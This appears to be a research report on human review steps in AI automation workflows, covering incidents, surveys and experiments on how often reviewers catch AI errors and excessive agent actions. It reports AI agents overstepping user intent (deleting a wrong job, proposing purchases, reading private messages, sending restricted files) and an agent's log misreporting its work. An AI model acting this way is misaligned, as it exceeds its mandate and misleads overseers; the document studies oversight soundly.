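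After its support bot invented a policy in April 2025, Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, began labelling AI replies to support emails rather than having people check them. Customers who had been logged out when they switched devices had emailed to ask why, and the bot, which signed itself "Sam", replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. A user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit, word spread among developers, and a wave of cancellations followed, according to Fortune. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised and announced the labels. Labels may make customers more careful, but wrong replies still reach them. Cursor has not published error rates from before or after the change.

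Other operators respond to errors with automatic checks. *Can n8n Workflows Trust AI Output in 2026?* (n8nguide, 2026), a self-published and unverified account, describes adding three layers of them after an AI output caused a $340 billing error for a client.

Incidents therefore lead to changes, but adding a human check is only one of them, and none of these organisations has published an escape rate to show whether its change worked. It is also unclear from these cases how often an incident leads to a review step, because news coverage favours large companies and spectacular failures. A shopkeeper who adds a Request Approval step after one embarrassing email has no reason to announce it.

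### How many companies have people check AI output

The newest survey with a published method comes from Zapier, which sells review steps. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports the answers of 518 American directors, vice presidents and top executives, whom the research firm Centiment surveyed for Zapier in July 2026. All of them worked at companies with at least 100 employees and a written AI policy. Their descriptions of their companies fall into four groups:

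| Approach to AI-powered work | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| People approve every action that is feasible to review manually | 26% |
| People approve most actions | 29% |
| AI acts alone on most tasks, and people step in only for high-stakes actions | 30% |
| AI works fully autonomously, without human approval | 15% |

Fifty-five percent report that people approve most AI actions or all that they feasibly can. This figure probably overstates how common the practice is among businesses in general, because companies without an AI policy could not take part. The survey also excluded very small companies like the shop, which are natural customers for a no-code tool. The answers reflect what executives believe about their companies, so Deloitte's managers, for example, could truthfully have described a review process in June 2025.

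In the survey's closest measure of incidents, 38% of the executives say their company has suffered negative consequences after using AI tools without human review. Within that group, 54% report spending significant time correcting or redoing work, 39% report delayed or lost revenue, and 36% report legal, regulatory or compliance consequences. Gillespie doesn't report how many of these companies then added a review step.

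Among executives whose companies had AI-related problems, 49% say their workplace has too much oversight of AI workflows, compared with 9% of other executives. Gillespie suggests that heavy oversight might cause failures, because reviewers approve work they have no time to check, or that companies that watch closely might notice more problems. Companies might also have added approvals after something went wrong, and their executives now find them excessive. In that case, incidents would be a major reason for adopting review. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to ask whether the problem or the oversight came first.

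Gillespie also claims that companies that approve every feasible action get no better output than those that step in only when the stakes are high. The published results don't compare the quality of the two groups' output, so this is an opinion.

The share is much lower under a stricter definition of checking. Macabacus, which sells review tools to finance and professional services firms, polled its own users and published the results in September 2026. According to Under30CEO's *AI Guardrails Lag as 62% See Errors Reach Clients*, 87% use AI at least weekly on financial models and client presentations, but only 23% work under all four safeguards it asked about: a named reviewer, a list of approved tools, a check of factual accuracy and a check against the company's brand. Some of the other 77% may still review AI work before sending it out, since a firm with a diligent reviewer but no brand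 check falls outside the 23%.

In the same poll, 62% of respondents think that at least one AI error reached a customer or a senior colleague in the past year. This figure combines two quite different events, since an error should reach a senior colleague if that person checks the work. It also relies on what respondents believed had happened, and nobody audited their work.

GrowwStacks, an agency that promotes n8n workflows, says that 78% of enterprises now require human review of AI-generated content before publication. It attributes the figure to "compliance surveys" but doesn't name any.

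### What vendors argue and what builders want

n8n opens its case for review with a story about an AI agent that works perfectly in testing. Once it is live, its owner has to explain to the head of sales why a potential customer received a promise of a 90% discount that doesn't exist. The story is made up, though the failure is easy to believe after Cursor's invented policy. From there n8n argues for review not only of permanent actions and messages to outsiders, but also of cases in which the input is unlike anything the model has handled before. These are sensible reasons for caution, but an invented incident can't tell an operator how often the real one happens or whether a reviewer would have stopped it.

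Zapier's argument includes some real users. John (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop in AI workflows*, describes three companies that have people review AI output:

- SkillStruct produces career recommendations with AI. A developer reads each one, and users see only those the developer approves.
- Tradesmen Agency processes invoices automatically. The workflow sends an invoice to a person if data are missing or contradictory, if it can't find the supplier in the records, or if the system's confidence in the result is too low.
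- ContentMonk automates 70% to 80% of its content work. A person approves the AI's brief before the AI writes a draft, then checks the draft against the customer's brand before publication.

John doesn't mention an incident behind any of these review steps. Tradesmen Agency uses review to handle invoices that the automation can't process with confidence, which would be useful even if the AI had never made a mistake. ContentMonk reviews drafts partly for taste, since an accurate draft may still not sound like the customer. John gives no error figures for any of the three companies.

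Some builders want a review step from the beginning. On Zapier's forum, Ebert (2025) asked how to receive each AI-written customer reply with the original email, then either answer "Ok" to send it or give feedback for a rewrite. In another online community, de Leeuw, in *Human in the loop sending emails with the AI agent army*, wanted his agent to send nothing until he replied with the word "approved". He was still building the agent and had not yet got the workflow to run properly, so he was almost certainly not reacting to its errors. Two posts don't show what most builders do, but they are first-hand evidence that some add review as a precaution.

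Review can also help get an automation accepted inside a company. John cites a figure that 38% of enterprise leaders don't trust AI vendors with security, and suggests that a human checkpoint improves the chance of winning them over. Whether the checkpoint justifies their trust depends on how many errors the reviewer catches.

Finally, some reviews have little to do with AI errors. Spector suggests using Zapier's review step to confirm that employees attached the right receipts to expense reports before the company pays. This check catches employees' mistakes, and companies would have required the same approval on paper long before they automated it.

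### Rules, contracts and someone to answer for the result

Regulation is the most common basis for AI approval policies in Zapier's survey. Gillespie reports that 66% of companies base their policies on regulatory or compliance requirements, 52% on whether an action can be undone, and 49% on its dollar value or business impact. Companies could give more than one answer. These answers cover how companies decide which actions need approval, so an incident could still have prompted the policy.

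Two European laws give operators a legal reason to add review steps. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene. A lender whose AI turns down loan applications therefore has a reason to add a human reviewer even if the AI has never made an error. A reviewer who approves every refusal without reading it would be a weak defence, because the AI would still in effect be making the decision.

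Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not yet apply, and neither they nor Article 22 of the GDPR would normally cover a reply about a parcel.

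A business can be liable for what its AI tells customers. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* recounts a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Such small-claims rulings bind only the parties, but the reasoning rests on ordinary law. If a shop's workflow promises a customer a refund, the shop can't count on blaming ChatGPT, so it has a reason to review such promises before sending them.

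Contracts create a similar incentive. A client can demand a refund for unreliable expert work, as the Australian government did, and a supplier may promise human review to win the contract.

Google gives publishers another reason to add review steps, because many of them rely on it for readers. On 1 October 2026, Google added to its website guidance that checking all AI-generated content by hand before publishing is "critical". Search Engine Journal's *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* notes that the previous version asked for accuracy but did not mention manual fact-checking. The new guidance also covers page titles and text descriptions of images, which a workflow may generate without anyone looking at them. It is not legally binding, but publishers that depend on search traffic may treat it as a requirement.

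In all of these situations, an organisation may need to show afterwards who decided what. n8n advises users to log every approval and rejection with the reviewer's identity, the time and the content, to trace faults and satisfy regulators. The log is useful even if the reviewer catches nothing, so an organisation can get the record it needs from a review step that stops very few errors.

### Does the reviewer just take the blame?

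A record of who approved what can also be used to assign blame. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the reviewer approved 20 wrong ones. The AI model wrote the errors, and the workflow's owner chose the model, the number of drafts and the information the reviewer could see. But when a customer complains, the audit log has the reviewer's name beside the approval. The objection to review steps is that their real function may be to let a company keep the speed of automation while holding an employee responsible for its mistakes.

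The worry about being blamed for AI errors has some basis. Of the executives in Zapier's survey whose companies had suffered from unreviewed AI, 38% say the company disciplined an employee or team or held them accountable. That is about one in seven of all the executives surveyed. The figure doesn't show whether those people had caused the error, had failed to check for it, or were simply in charge.

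Amazon attributed both of its incidents to "user error". GeekWire notes that news outlets used the December case to raise the question of who, or what, is responsible when an AI agent gets something wrong. In the March case, an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool, and somebody had left the wiki out of date. Amazon's statement also assigns some responsibility to the company's systems, which it says let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have. Neither incident proves that Amazon used its engineers as scapegoats, but both show how easily an error with several causes can be blamed on the last person involved.

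Defenders of review reply that the alternative is worse, because without a named person nobody answers for the decision. In an IBTimes Australia opinion piece, a former trial lawyer argues that companies lose control of AI gradually, as it takes over work from people and nobody records who is now responsible for that work. The lawyer proposes that a company should be able to name who approved the tool and who can switch it off. Those people need not be the reviewer. In the shop, the owner decided to let ChatGPT write to customers, and an employee who approves the drafts has no say in that decision.

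A review step works only if the reviewer has the time and power to reject a draft. Salesforce warns in its training material that adding a policy or a review step doesn't by itself make oversight effective. An employee who has to review 400 drafts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, including any time spent looking up the order. If the owner has also chosen "Continue run" without a separate branch, the email will go out even if the reviewer rejects it, and it would be unfair to hold the reviewer responsible for the result.

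In Air Canada's case, the tribunal held the company responsible for its chatbot's words. A company that puts an employee between the chatbot and the customer remains just as responsible to that customer, but inside the company, the owner can still blame the employee. It would be fair to hold each of them responsible for what they control. The owner would answer for the workload, the settings and the information on the reviewer's screen, and the reviewer would answer for decisions that a careful person could have got right under those conditions. To divide blame this way, the owner needs to know how many errors a careful person catches.

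## How many errors do reviewers catch in AI-generated output?

Nobody appears to have published the share of AI errors that reviewers catch in Zapier, Make or n8n. The platforms' logs don't record which approved drafts were wrong, so the share can't be calculated from them. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people check AI output, or material they believe is AI output, and the researchers know where the errors are. Reviewers in these experiments catch between a fifth and four fifths of the errors.

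Most of the experiments use seeded errors because natural ones are hard to count. Counting natural errors requires an answer key, and documents written by experts are less reliable keys than one might expect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 notes written by clinicians, from two public collections, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was strict, since a good note can leave out much of what a doctor and patient discuss. Even so, researchers who treated such notes as the truth would count errors in the key as reviewers' mistakes. Seeded errors avoid this problem, but researchers choose them, so they may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a model makes.

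### Physicians and AI-drafted replies

The study most similar to the shop's email step is a simulation with doctors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a digest for clinicians, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, including false statements and harmful omissions. On average, the physicians failed to fix two thirds of the drafts with errors, and only one of the 20 fixed all four.

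At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, which makes at least 52 misses out of a possible 80. The average implies a total of about 53, so the errors must have been about equally hard to catch, and one unusually obscure mistake can't explain the result. Four errors are still a small sample of the mistakes a draft can contain.

If the shop's reviewer caught errors at the same rate as these physicians, about 33 of the 50 wrong replies in the running example would reach customers, compared with 20 at a 60% catch rate. The escape rate would be 3.3%. The physicians were working in their own field, and 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use, and 70% that they were accurate.

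Biro and colleagues checked whether the error was still in the reply when the physician sent it, so a physician who noticed something odd but left it in would count as having missed it. The one-third figure is therefore the share of errors that a reviewer both recognises and removes (s × a in the product u × s × a), and the catch rate alone could be somewhat higher. The combined figure is probably more useful to an operator, because the customer sees only what is sent. A false-alarm rate would be hard to define in this design, since a physician may reword a correct draft without thinking it wrong.

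The physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, even though an omission leaves no wrong sentence for the reviewer to notice. Fox and colleagues, who discuss the same experiment, put the catch rate at roughly a quarter to a third for each kind of error.

AI models that check other models' work show a much larger gap between detecting omissions and detecting added or altered content. Fox and colleagues removed a known fact from a clinical note and had an AI checker score both the damaged note and the intact one. Eight versions of a simple checker picked out the damaged note 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would achieve 50%, and 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered. In a real workflow, the checker gets only one version of the note. Under that condition, the two designs that caught the most omissions flagged 40% to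 42% of the notes with something missing, but also 32% of the complete ones.

The results improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One such method caught 24.6% of the omissions with 2.7% false alarms, and another caught 36.9% with 6.2%. The physicians' results on omissions fall in about the same range, though Fox and colleagues warn that the tasks and texts differ too much for more than a rough comparison. A shop owner who replaces the human reviewer with a second AI model can't rely on it to notice that a reply ignored half the customer's question.

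Clinic staff often don't use the AI's draft at all. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one study, staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts, and in another, about 20% of 9,621. In a third, the share used rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

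Discarding an AI draft keeps it from misleading a patient, but it doesn't necessarily mean the clinician caught an error. The tone may have been wrong, or it may have been quicker to start again. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, that editing an AI's reply may take longer than writing one. The shop's reviewer has a queue of drafts and an "Approve" button, and will probably use far more of the drafts than a physician does. The simulation by Biro and colleagues is therefore a better guide for the shop than the low usage of drafts in clinics.

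Hu and colleagues also include a study of replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If physicians missed two thirds of those too, they would send nearly five dangerous replies in every 100. The actual rate may be lower, because GPT-4 is an old model and a dangerous mistake may be easier to notice than an average one.

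### Checking a number against its source

People do much better when they have to check a single number and the right answer is on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 American crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a statement above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker decided whether it was correct. ("Scopes" sort a company's emissions by source, such as its own operations or the electricity it buys.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without using AI, and modelled the errors on those that language models had made with similar tables. They scored only the last seven tables, four with a wrong statement and three with a correct one.

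The catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error. The workers caught 82% of slips such as confused digits and about 77% of numbers that were in the table but belonged to a different year or scope. They caught 31% of numbers that looked right but broke the reporting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

All three kinds of error have equivalents in the shop. A mistyped order number is a digit slip, a delivery date copied from the customer's previous order is a value from the wrong cell, and a promised refund on goods that the shop's policy excludes breaks the rules. Having the policy open in another window may not help much if the reviewer doesn't really understand it.

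Lack of knowledge also caused false alarms. Seeing why one statement about the company BlackBerry was correct required knowing two different methods of accounting for electricity, and 79% of the workers rejected it. The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the overall false-alarm rate. If the four wrong statements were one digit slip, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one breach of the rules, the workers caught about 67% of the errors on average. They judged about 67% of all seven statements correctly, so they would have rejected about a third of the three correct ones. Without BlackBerry, the estimate drops to about 10%.

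Beck and colleagues also tested what makes some reviewers better than others. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct statements. Attitude was a stronger predictor than age, sex or ethnicity. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so the result doesn't show that an operator could improve a reviewer by making them more suspicious.

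Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. They were no more accurate than the workers who weren't offered a bonus. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely, or the workers may already have been trying their best. Extra effort also wouldn't help much with a rule they didn't understand.

Time spent reviewing had a modest effect at most. A simple comparison found almost no correlation between time and accuracy. Once Beck and colleagues controlled for attitude and other characteristics, slower workers caught more errors but also objected to more correct statements. On each of the last seven tables, the workers took an average of 48 seconds to check one number against the table directly below it. The employee with 400 drafts to review in a day has only about 72 seconds for each whole email.

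The experiment also tested whether extra work discourages people from objecting. Half the workers had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a statement. These workers missed more errors but rejected fewer correct statements. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the regression showed no difference in accuracy. The paper's abstract gives a more negative summary, that the requirement "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

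The requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to object, with or without good reason. Whether that is harmful depends on the workflow. More than half of the scored statements in this experiment were wrong. In a workflow where 95% of drafts are right, the same reluctance would prevent many more needless objections and cause fewer missed errors than it did here, although a missed error may do far more harm than a delayed reply.

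### Experts who had already formed an opinion

Reviewers might do better if they worked out their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and rated each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw an AI's score and reasons for each rating, marked how much they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers warned them to verify the AI's work and not copy it, but didn't mention that they had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

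The experts caught 44% of 26 planted errors, with an error counted as caught if they marked clear disagreement with the score. They also disagreed with 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 51% of the scores that were too high but only 40% of those that were too low. They caught larger errors more often, with rates of 29% for scores off by two points, 41% for those off by three, and 55% for those off by four.

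In nearly half of their checks, the experts therefore missed even an AI score at the opposite end of the scale from the original. Dong and colleagues had also removed planted errors that the experts could not have verified from the video alone, so the remaining ones should have been relatively fair tests. But teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts often disagreed with one another before they saw any AI scores. It is much easier to agree on whether a delivery date is right.

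A whole panel can miss an error when its members don't know the subject well enough. In one naturally occurring case, a biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so adding more reviewers of the same kind would not have helped. One expert commented that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge.

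The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without acting on it. But in this study, keeping one's own rating is often the right response to a bad AI score.

In the shop's workflow, the reviewer has no earlier answer to fall back on, so if they notice a problem and do nothing, the AI's version goes out. An operator can still use the experiment's 44% and 10% figures, but can't assume that doing nothing is harmless, as it was in the experiment.

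### When wrong advice shapes the answer

Other experiments with doctors measure how much bad AI advice damages the doctor's own judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with suggestions from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases.

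The physicians with flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The figures for first choices allow a rough comparison, although neither score is a catch rate. The averages for the group offered some wrong advice include three cases in which the advice was sound. If these physicians did as well on those three as the control group did overall, they would have been right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. This estimate assumes that all six cases were equally hard. It also overstates how well review works, because some of these physicians never looked at the advice and so had no chance to catch its errors.

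Radiologists did far worse in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. With each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

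Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and reading a mammogram takes more judgement than checking a parcel's delivery date. But the experiment shows that even trained people can make many errors when shown a plausible wrong answer. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

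A radiologist could also have rejected the wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong category, so these percentages are minimum catch rates. False-alarm rates can be calculated directly, because any radiologist who chose a wrong category when the suggestion was right must have overruled it. That happened in 18% to 20% of cases, with little difference between novices and experts, although experts corrected more than twice the share of wrong suggestions that novices did.

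### Checking without any AI

People missed errors in written work long before AI-generated output existed. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had students inspect a spreadsheet with seeded errors. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. They knew they were looking for errors and had no other task, so they were better placed to find them than an employee who approves emails between phone calls.

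Proofreading one's own typing works even less well. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to one of three ways of entering data from paper forms. One group typed everything once, another typed it once and then checked the screen against the paper by eye, and a third typed everything twice, with the computer flagging each mismatch. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as typing twice, and was not significantly better than not checking at all.

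This result can't be converted into a catch rate, and students checking their own work may miss mistakes that another person would see. But it suggests that reading two columns of numbers side by side is a poor use of a reviewer. If the shop's workflow already has the delivery date in a database, a filter can compare it with the date in the draft more reliably than a person can.

A reviewer can miss a third of an AI's errors without trusting it too much, since Panko's students missed about the same share with no machine to defer to. Beck and colleagues had no group that read the emissions tables without suggestions, so they can't separate the effect of the AI label from the difficulty of the task.

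### What court filings can and can't show

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from lawyers who cite cases that don't exist. In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them $5,000. One of the lawyers had tried to check a citation by asking ChatGPT whether the case was real. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-invented material held hundreds of cases by the end of 2025.

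These cases show that such errors get past professionals who have a strong personal interest in catching them, but we can't calculate a catch rate from them. That would require the total number of invented citations that AI models gave to lawyers. Most of these go unrecorded, either because a lawyer deletes them before filing or because neither the judge nor the opposing side looks them up. A few hundred cases could be what remains after lawyers delete 99% of false citations, or they could be the small part of the problem that courts have noticed so far while lawyers delete only 30%.

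The trend is just as hard to interpret, because the number of cases could rise if lawyers have become careless, if more of them use AI, or if judges have started looking. The count also doesn't separate lawyers who looked up a citation and missed the problem from those who never looked. In the product u × s × a, the first is a failure of s and the second is a failure of u, and they require different remedies.

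In court, the opposing side gains by exposing a false citation. A customer who receives the wrong delivery date may just shop elsewhere without complaining. A shop's lack of complaints is therefore even weaker evidence of effective review than a lawyer's lack of sanctions.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

The table collects the experiments that yield a catch rate or something close to one.

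| Study | Reviewers | Kind of error | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Slips such as confused digits | 82% | About a third across all correct statements (estimate) |
| Beck and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Value from the wrong year or scope | About 77% | As above |
| Beck and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Value that breaks the reporting rules | 31% | As above |
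| Panko | Students, no AI involved | Seeded errors in a spreadsheet | 63% | – |
| Dong and colleagues | People with teaching experience | AI score moved by two points or more | 44% | 10% |
| Biro and colleagues | Primary-care physicians | False statements and omissions in drafted replies | About 33%, counting only errors removed before sending | – |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists, from inexperienced to very experienced | Wrong category suggested for a mammogram | At least 20% to 46% | 18% to 20% |

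Reviewers catch the highest share of errors when they check one value and the evidence is next to it. Beck's crowdworkers, who had no special training, caught far more digit slips than the physicians caught mistakes in replies to patients. The physicians had to read a whole message, compare it with the patient's question, and think of what the draft should have contained. If a shop owner's review request includes only the draft, the reviewer's job is more like the physicians', but adding the order record makes it more like the crowdworkers', at least for dates and order numbers.

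Reviewers who lack the relevant knowledge can miss errors even when the evidence is in front of them. The crowdworkers had the rules on their screen, and all 12 experts missed the biology error even though the video was available. The most experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced. For the shop, this suggests that a temporary worker could check tracking numbers, but that somebody who knows the refund policy should check promises about refunds.

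Some of the difference comes from how readily reviewers object. Averaged over all kinds of error, the crowdworkers caught about 67%, compared with 44% for the experts in the video study, but on the estimate above they also rejected about three times as large a share of correct output. At these rates, crowdworkers reviewing the shop's 1,000 drafts would stop about 33 of the 50 wrong replies and about 315 of the 950 correct ones, while the video experts would stop 22 wrong replies and 95 correct ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a delay does. Comparing reviewers requires their false-alarm rates as well as their catch rates, because a reviewer who declined every draft would catch 100% of the errors.

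Errors were also much more common in the experiments than in most live workflows. Four of seven scored statements were wrong in Beck's experiment, as were four of 18 drafts in the physicians' simulation and 12 of the 40 mammogram suggestions after the first ten. Only one in 20 drafts that the shop's reviewer sees is wrong, which may make errors harder to notice. The volunteers also took part for only about an hour, while the shop's employee returns to the queue every day. For both reasons, the table's figures may be optimistic for routine work.

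An operator's catch rate is therefore an average that depends on the mix of errors the workflow produces. Suppose that of the shop's 50 wrong drafts, 20 have a date from the wrong order, 20 misapply the returns policy, and ten leave out information the customer needs. If the reviewer catches 77% of the wrong dates, 31% of the policy errors and 30% of the omissions, in line with the experiments, they would catch about 49% of the wrong drafts, or roughly 25 of the 50.

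Now the owner switches to a better model, which no longer mixes up dates but still makes the other mistakes. The reviewer catches about nine of the 30 remaining errors, so the catch rate falls to 31%, even though the reviewer is working as well as before. Fewer wrong replies reach customers, about 21 instead of 25, but they are the ones a reviewer is least able to recognise.

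## How well do people judge the actions an agent asks to take?

If the shop replaces its drafting step with an agent, the reviewer has to judge actions as well as drafts. Some requests are a single line, such as "refund order 4417, $86". That line doesn't show whether the customer wanted a refund, so reading it carefully isn't enough to judge it. In experiments on decisions like this, people approved between 24% and 86% of the actions they should have refused.

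### What a reviewer has to know

To judge an action, a reviewer has to know what the user asked for, exactly what the action will do, and how the agent's earlier steps relate to it. The approval request usually shows only the action itself, and sometimes only part of it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, logs cases in which its agents went further than their users intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from that log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. As with the similarly named Meridian companies, a reviewer couldn't have spotted the mistake from the prompt alone. The same thing could happen in the shop when a customer with two open orders writes "please cancel my order".

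The agent's account of what it has done can also be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

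Earlier steps matter most when a request looks harmless on its own. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But the file contains the raw invoice rows, which the user ruled out, and a reviewer who sees only the request cannot tell.

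People who work with agents professionally seem to judge actions on similar grounds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. It also found that people often understand an agent mainly through what they can see of it.

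### Actions that go beyond the task

Yan tested how well people notice when an agent oversteps. In the study, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assistant took or proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them. These seven included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

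One group had to approve or deny every action. They denied 59.7% of the excess actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones, and spent an average of about eight seconds on each action.

Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts an action as excessive if the task didn't call for it, even if the user might have welcomed it. In this group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, the group approved 32% of the excessive actions. In the shop, an employee who approves a refund that nobody requested is spending the owner's money, so the extra action is less likely to be welcome.

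The other two groups received fewer prompts. An AI model screened the actions for one group and forwarded only those it classified as needing a human decision. The other group wrote standing rules before the day began.

| Who decides | Participants | Prompts per person | Excess actions approved when prompted | Excess actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
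| An AI model first, then the person | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| The person's own rules first, then the person | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The model let eight routine actions run and sent ten to the participants, including all seven excess ones. Although this screening was close to the best possible, the participants still approved nearly half of the excess actions. The six-point difference from the first group is well within the margin of error of about 12 points on Yan's main comparisons. Removing eight routine prompts therefore saved effort but didn't clearly make people better or worse at judging the rest.

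The third group had to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 excess actions this group faced, the rules blocked 31, allowed 15 and left 199 for the participants to decide when prompted. The participants approved 133 of those 199.

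"Ask" was often a sensible choice, because a rule such as never spending money would have blocked the ride to the airport that the user had requested. Three of the four categories mixed necessary and excessive actions. In the fourth, private information, every action was excessive, so "never" would not have blocked anything necessary. The participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". When the assistant then asked to read private messages, 17 of the 23 agreed.

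Overall, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer excess actions than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Its 14.5-point gap with the model-screened group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

It isn't clear why people with rules approved so much more when prompted. Part of the reason may be that those most likely to refuse had chosen "never" and so got no prompt, but this can't explain the whole difference. For a $12 travel insurance policy, 31 of the 35 participants with rules got a prompt and 19 approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would be 54%, compared with 35% among people asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing rules makes people feel that they have already dealt with the danger, but the experiment didn't test this.

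The study was a simulation that took about 11 minutes, involved no real money or messages, and had at most 44 people in each group. After the first 100 submissions, Yan assigned all new participants to the group with rules, which was smaller than the others, so the comparison is no longer fully random. In the original random sample, the group with rules still did 25 points worse than approving every action, but it had only 16 people. The 40.3% figure is unaffected because none of the later participants joined the group that approved everything.

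### What the prompt shows

The participants in that study saw a plain description of each action, including any amount or recipient. Hossain and colleagues tested whether reviewers do better when they see more. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one 12 requests from an agent that handled email, cloud documents or purchasing. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction set by the user. Four groups of 20 volunteers each used a different prompt, and together they made 960 decisions.

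| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The same, with the exact values the agent would pass to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
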